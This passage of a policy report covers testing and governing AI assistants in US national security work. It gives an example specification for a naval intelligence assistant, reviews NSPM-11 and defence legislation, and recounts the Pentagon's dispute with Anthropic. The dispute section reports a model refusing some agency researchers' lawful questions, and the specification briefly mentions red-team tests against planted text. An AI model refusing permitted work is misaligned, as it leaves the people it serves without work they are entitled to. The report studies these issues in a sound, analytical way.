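Official guidance helps less in deciding who should do the testing. The Federation of American Scientists criticises a US plan for assessing the cyber abilities of advanced models because the director of the National Security Agency would both set the standard and decide which models meet it. No outsider could catch a mistake. The same concern applies to a small purchase. The branch that wants the naval assistant knows best which errors matter, but it also wants the assistant to pass. It should rank the harms, and a separate test office should write the hidden questions and grade the answers. This takes longer and needs more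 cleared staff, which is easier to justify for an intelligence assistant than for a tool that fills in travel forms.

### The specification on one page

The table below summarizes the example. Its pass marks and staff results are all illustrative, and an agency would replace them with its own.

| Item | Pass mark (illustration) | Staff today (illustration) | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Answers questions about foreign naval forces from documents the user may open, with citations | – | – |
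| Forbidden uses | Targeting; watch lists; release when nobody has read the cited documents | – | Software blocks whatever it can |
| Access | No answer reveals text that the user may not open | Not measured | 300 attempts on 300 different restricted documents, plus inspection of the access rule |
| Severe errors | At most 3 in 400 answers, which supports a rate below about 2% | 2% | Two analysts read every answer |
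| Complete answers | The low end of the 95% range is no more than 3 points below staff | 83% | Staff and assistant answer the same 400 questions |
| Citation support | At least 279 of 300 claims | 91% | One claim from each of 300 answers |
| Calibration | Error of at most 0.05 | Not measured | 2,000 short questions with checked keys |
| Abstention | Declines at least 90 of 100 questions that the documents can't settle, and answers at least 85% of the others | 84 of 100; 88% | Hidden questions of both types |
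| Planted text | Attackers succeed within 100 tries in at most 5 of 50 scenarios | Not measured | Independent attackers who know the defences |
| Consistency | Two runs agree at least 90% of the time | Two analysts agree 80% of the time | 200 questions, 20 runs each |
| Reconstruction | Reviewers can reconstruct at least 95 of 100 answers | 70 of 100 | One working day for each answer |
| Currency | Answers use a new document within an hour in at least 95 of 100 cases | Next day | Testers replace 100 documents |
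| Use by analysts | No more errors in finished drafts, and at least 20% less time | – | 40 analysts, with and without the assistant |
| Updates | Meets the same marks again | – | Retest according to the type of change |

The table contains eleven tests. If a good assistant had a 95% chance of passing each one, and the results were independent, it would have only a 57% chance of passing them all. The agency should therefore decide in advance which failures end the purchase. For the naval assistant, failing on access or on severe errors would end it. After any other failure, the vendor may fix the problem and retake the test once with new questions, or the agency may approve the assistant for a narrower task.

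## What do the rules require now, and who can enforce them?

The agency in the naval example chose its own pass marks because the main US rules don't set any. The rules require national security agencies to adopt AI quickly, test it, and make sure no supplier can switch it off, but they leave nearly every number to the agency. Outsiders have few ways to make an agency comply.

### What NSPM-11 orders

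President Trump signed the memorandum, published as the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June 2026. It covers the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and other agencies that use national security systems. It has four pillars:

- Adoption: agencies must speed up their use of AI and give staff the most advanced models "without delay".
- Adaptation: they should adapt commercial or open-source products from a range of suppliers, and may customise or build their own where security or the mission rules those out.
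- Assurance: systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and agencies must test them. No company or adversary may be able to disable or degrade a system that personnel depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.
- Accountability: agencies may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for this.

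The memorandum defines the four technical terms. A reliable system performs "as required, without failure, under given conditions". A robust system maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including some outside its intended use. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor and correct a system.

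No language model works without failure, and the memorandum doesn't specify what "as required" means, so an agency has to decide that before it can apply the first definition. An error rate of 2% might be acceptable for travel forms but not for warnings of an attack.

### How it differs from the 2024 memorandum

NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25, which President Biden issued in October 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismisses the new memorandum's assurances about constitutional rights as lip service.

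Two former officials, writing separately in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, are less critical of the text. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change, because both memorandums keep humans accountable for what AI does. Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, points to a change in testing. The Biden approach sent frontier models to NIST for voluntary tests and pressed for shared international norms. The new approach brings testing inside the national security agencies and makes assurance a term of the contract.

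The new approach could turn out stricter in this respect, since a supplier can withdraw from a voluntary test more easily than from a contract. A framework that accompanied NSM-25 had prohibited some uses of AI, such as sending out intelligence reports based solely on its output without sufficiently warning the reader. NSPM-11 cancelled NSM-25 "and associated guidance" immediately, but gave officials 90 days to write a new governance policy. Separate rules such as ICD 203 stayed in force.

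### What is due, and when

The 2026 defence authorisation act, which Congress passed in December 2025, adds more duties. The act's deadlines below come from *The NDAA*, an Institute for Law & AI analysis (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The first two dates below follow from the 90-day and 120-day limits in NSPM-11.

| Date | What is due | Under |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 | An updated directive on autonomous weapons; a policy for governing AI in national security systems; a classified annex; a plan for computing power | NSPM-11 |
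| 3 October 2026 | Faster buying from several suppliers; a training curriculum; a strategy for risk and assurance; standard testing methods | NSPM-11 |
| 31 January 2027 | A report to Congress on evaluating and governing advanced AI | 2026 act |
| 1 June 2027 | A standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models | 2026 act |
| 1 January 2028 | Assessments of the Pentagon's major AI systems | 2026 act |

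Outsiders may never see some of these documents, because the annex is classified and agencies will publish their testing methods only "where appropriate". There was already little public information about whether the act's deadlines were being met. The Pentagon had until 1 April to set up the committee that must write the January report. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that it had done so, but the Pentagon doesn't have to announce the committee and may have set it up anyway.

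A bigger problem is that the Pentagon had to speed up its buying almost eight months before the assessment framework is due, and 15 months before it must finish assessing its major systems. It could buy a model, deploy it and replace it without ever completing the required assessment. The act also counts a system as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. The naval assistant, with its 300 analysts, would not count, even though its errors could send a patrol ship to the wrong place.

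Section 1513 of the act also calls for a security framework that covers data poisoning and tampering, and for rules that apply it to contractors. According to Lawfare, section 6602 requires each intelligence agency to track qualities of its AI systems such as efficacy, fairness, transparency and accountability, and section 6603 calls for testing standards based on risk.

Congress has not finished the next year's defense bill. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July 2026 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate's version never reached a vote, and negotiators have been trying to merge the two. *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (Legal 500, 2026) predicted that a final bill would become law, but not before December and probably without the more partisan House provisions. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy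 Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a late push to add limits on exports of AI chips.

A House subcommittee's draft from May, printed in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would fill some gaps if enacted. It would create a programme for reporting AI incidents in the Pentagon and require the department to set rules on testing, human involvement and auditability for AI that materially influences decisions about the use of force. Those rules could cover a system that only writes advice. The draft also includes a framework for bringing new models into service quickly. The Senate's bill would require testing and human-oversight rules before anyone develops or fields AI in weapons, according to the bill-summary site PolicyRisk.

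### Which properties the rules cover

The table compares the properties covered so far with the public text of NSPM-11 and the 2026 act. "Named" means the rules mention something close to the property without specifying what a system must do.

| Property | What the AI rules contain | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "Reliability", with no error rate | Required, without a pass mark |
| Calibration and abstention | Nothing | Absent |
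| Attribution | Nothing | Absent |
| Resistance to manipulation | "Robustness"; security tests; a framework covering poisoning and tampering | Required, without a pass mark |
| Consistency | Nothing on repeated or reworded questions | Absent |
| Freedom from slant | A ban on ideological bias | Required, but undefined |
| Auditability | Monitoring, as part of "controllability"; tracking of transparency by intelligence agencies | Named |
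| Current information | Access to new models, but nothing on new documents | Absent |
| Human review | Responsible commanders; training for staff | Named |
| Control over changes | Government approval of material changes | Required |

The rules are strictest about security and control, and least detailed about what makes text usable as analysis. ICD 203 and ICD 206 fill part of this gap, because an agency must meet them even if a model wrote the first draft. But they do not bind the agency's supplier. If a model's output assigns 95% confidence to guesses, the agency has broken its own standards, while the supplier may have met every term of the contract. An agency that wants calibrated probabilities or sound citations has to require them in the contract.

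The ban on bias has a different weakness, which is that NSPM-11 defines eleven terms but not "ideological bias". An earlier order, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) dates to July 2025, already barred the government from using models with ideological biases. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) calls it uncertain how the big AI companies will carry out that order. The law firm also notes that section 6603 gives intelligence officials no authority to make a vendor alter a model "to favor a particular viewpoint", so an official who thinks a model leans left can't use that section to demand that it lean right. Swapping the parties or countries in a question, as described under consistency, avoids much of the argument over what counts as bias because nobody has to decide first which opinion is correct.

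### What a buyer can do to a supplier

Buyers can enforce the rules mainly through their contracts. Under NSPM-11, agency heads must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the four pillars. They can grant waivers of up to a year, and must report each one to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The pillars include reliability and robustness, so an agency could use this clause against a supplier whose product keeps failing its tests, although most commentary treats it as a threat to suppliers that restrict how the government uses their models.

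The ban on disabling a system is hard to meet. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company has the capability to cut them off. A contract can forbid a supplier to do this and punish it afterwards, but a company that runs the model on its own servers can still shut it off. To remove that capability, an agency needs its own copy of the model on computers it controls, and must then maintain that copy itself.

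Access for testers is less assured. NSPM-11 proposes a test range and joint exercises in which teams attack models, but only with "willing" companies. An agency that wants to see a supplier's logs, try a model before release or attack the full system should get those rights in writing before it signs a contract, while it still has other offers. A Senate Armed Services Committee bill may strengthen agencies' position a little. According to the committee's summary, the bill would make contractors justify restrictions on technical data, though the larger debate concerns the right to repair equipment.

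The right to refuse an update matters because a new version can be worse at a task the old one did well. But the right is of little use if the agency has no test to run and approves whatever arrives. Refusing an update can also leave open a security hole that foreign services already know about. A sensible contract would let the supplier send urgent security fixes separately from changes in the model's behaviour. It would also keep the old version available while the agency tests the new one, and let the agency go back to it if the new one fails.

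Finally, an agency can switch suppliers. NSPM-11 calls for rapid access to models from several suppliers, which Nguyen sees as a hedge against any one of them becoming a choke point. But an agency can switch quickly only if it owns its test questions and can move its documents and instructions to another system. Using several models also doesn't give an agency several independent opinions, as the correlated forecasting errors showed. The government also rules out some suppliers. The 2026 act bars the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek and companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with case-by-case waivers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. In 2026 the Pentagon also excluded an American supplier.

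### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The two sides then disagreed about limits on the use of Claude, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) recounts. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. When talks failed, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws on 3 March 2026, which let him bar its products from Pentagon contracts.

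The Pentagon argues that forces in combat can't depend on a tool whose maker may object to the mission. Its evidence, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also asserted that a potential operation would breach its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

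Anthropic replied that the designation was arbitrary, exceeded the department's legal powers and punished the company for speaking publicly. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic had resolved the refusals and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment.

Two courts reached different results because the two designations rest on different laws. On 27 August a federal court in California struck down the first designation and issued a permanent injunction. The law behind that designation concerns the risk that an "adversary" may compromise a system. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the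 other law, FASCSA, by two votes to one. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority held that the government didn't have to show malice, and that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. The majority found that the department had skipped required procedures but that this did no harm. It also concluded that the designation followed from a refused contract term, not from Anthropic's speech. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this law, too, requires malicious intent.

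The appeals ruling stands for now, so contractors can still be ordered to remove Anthropic's products from Pentagon work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because this court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

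The court only had to decide whether the secretary's concern was reasonable, and a few incidents were enough for that. Those incidents don't show how often Claude refuses lawful military work, or whether it does so more often than its competitors. A buyer can measure this part of the dispute. Testing every supplier's model on several hundred approved tasks would have given both sides refusal rates to compare.

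No test could settle the rest, because the contractual limits concern which uses are permitted, not how well the model performs. The Pentagon has a good reason to want certainty before it builds a system around one model, and Anthropic was free to decline the contract. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the court counted Anthropic's expressed concerns about the government's "AI-first" strategy in favour of the designation. If so, the ruling gives a company that thinks its model is unfit for some military task a reason to withhold a warning that buyers need.

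### Who can make an agency comply

The government can use these levers against suppliers, but there are very few ways to hold agencies to the rules, because NSPM-11 creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. An analyst given an untested assistant, or a citizen it wrongly describes as a suspect, can't sue the agency for ignoring the memorandum and would have to rely on some other law. Courts also tend to defer to the government on national security, and in the Anthropic case the judges resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour.

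Enforcement therefore falls mainly to Congress and to the heads of the agencies that run the programmes. Horowitz warns that such a system works only if the people in charge respect outside checks, and he doubts that this White House does. Congress controls the money and can demand information. The 2026 act entitles it to a briefing after each major milestone in the assessment work and to written notice whenever the Pentagon waives its directive on autonomous weapons, in both cases within 30 days. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and have promised intense oversight of Pentagon contracts.

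Nguyen wants Congress to write the main parts of NSPM-11 into law and to pay for independent evaluation. A law would survive a change of president, but a memorandum may not, as happened with NSM-25. Congress should probably leave technical thresholds out of the law, since they would soon be out of date. It could instead require each agency to set pass marks before buying a model and to report the results to cleared congressional staff.

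### Britain and NATO

Britain's main defence rules on AI are in JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence directive described in the section on testing. It requires teams to include AI risks in a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This gives a British project team a more definite task than NSPM-11 gives an American one. But JSP 936 is also an internal policy, and the ministry enforces it on itself.

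In their Alan Turing Institute study, Hughes and colleagues proposed going further by formally accrediting AI systems used in intelligence analysis and strategic decisions. A system would have to meet minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and come with a record of its biases. Accreditation could save much repeated work, because a small agency could rely on tests that a larger one had already paid for. It would also give ministers a simple answer when they ask whether anyone has checked the system.

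A certificate covers one version and one set of uses, so staff could continue to trust it after an update had made it out of date. It may also make staff check less, as the West Point cadets' response to claims of testing suggests. An accreditation scheme would need to state the permitted task, the version and the measured error rate on the certificate, and withdraw it when any of them changed.

NATO's 2021 AI strategy has six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Traceability is notable because none of NSPM-11's four technical terms requires it. But NATO leaves its members to apply the principles, so an ally that receives an AI-assisted assessment from Washington can't assume that it meets the ally's own standards of evidence. The ally could ask for the sources, model version and test results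 along with the assessment.

### Speed first or tests first?

The case for speed is that waiting also does harm. Staff keep working with slower tools, and NSPM-11 claims that competitors are adopting military AI with little regard for oversight. Hegseth's January 2026 memo says "speed wins" and accepts imperfect alignment as a smaller risk than delay. Supporters can add that current methods also produce errors, and that human analysts did not have to pass an acceptance test before they started. A model will probably be obsolete by the time a two-year assessment of it is complete.

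The opposing case is that fielding a system before testing it moves the risk from the programme office to people who never agreed to bear it, such as the analyst who trusts a false summary, the crew that sails because of it, and civilians near a target. Reviewers won't reliably catch the errors, and an adversary may find a weakness before the agency does. Congress recognised both sides of this disagreement in section 1513, which directs the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing security risks.

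Each side has a good answer to the other. Those who favor testing first can say that a test takes weeks or months, not years, if the agency prepares for it. Ten analysts working full-time could write the naval assistant's 1,000 hidden questions in about five weeks, before any supplier has delivered a product. Those who favor using the models sooner can say that a test can't reproduce every real condition, so some faults will appear only in use, and an agency that waits for complete assurance will wait forever.

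Suppose a test would delay the naval assistant by three months, during which analysts would ask it 25,000 questions, and that staff now make severe errors in 2% of answers, or 500 over that period. If the assistant's rate is 0.5%, it would make 125 severe errors, so the delay leads to 375 more. If its rate is 4%, it would make 1,000, so the delay prevents 500. On these figures, waiting is the better choice if the agency thinks there is more than a 43% chance (375 / 875) that the assistant has the higher rate. This leaves out the time the assistant would save, which favours deploying it sooner, and attacks by an opponent, which favour waiting.

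While the agency runs the test of 400 answers described earlier, 40 of its 300 analysts could use the assistant under close review. The good assistant would make about two severe errors in the test and the bad one about 16, so the agency would almost certainly detect the bad one. If the 40 analysts ask their share of the questions, a bad assistant would cause about 67 extra severe errors before reviewers caught any, compared with 500 if all 300 analysts used it. Even three months may be too long in a war, as Transportation Command's two weeks of building applications suggest, but an agency that wrote its questions in peacetime could still run 400 of them in a few days.
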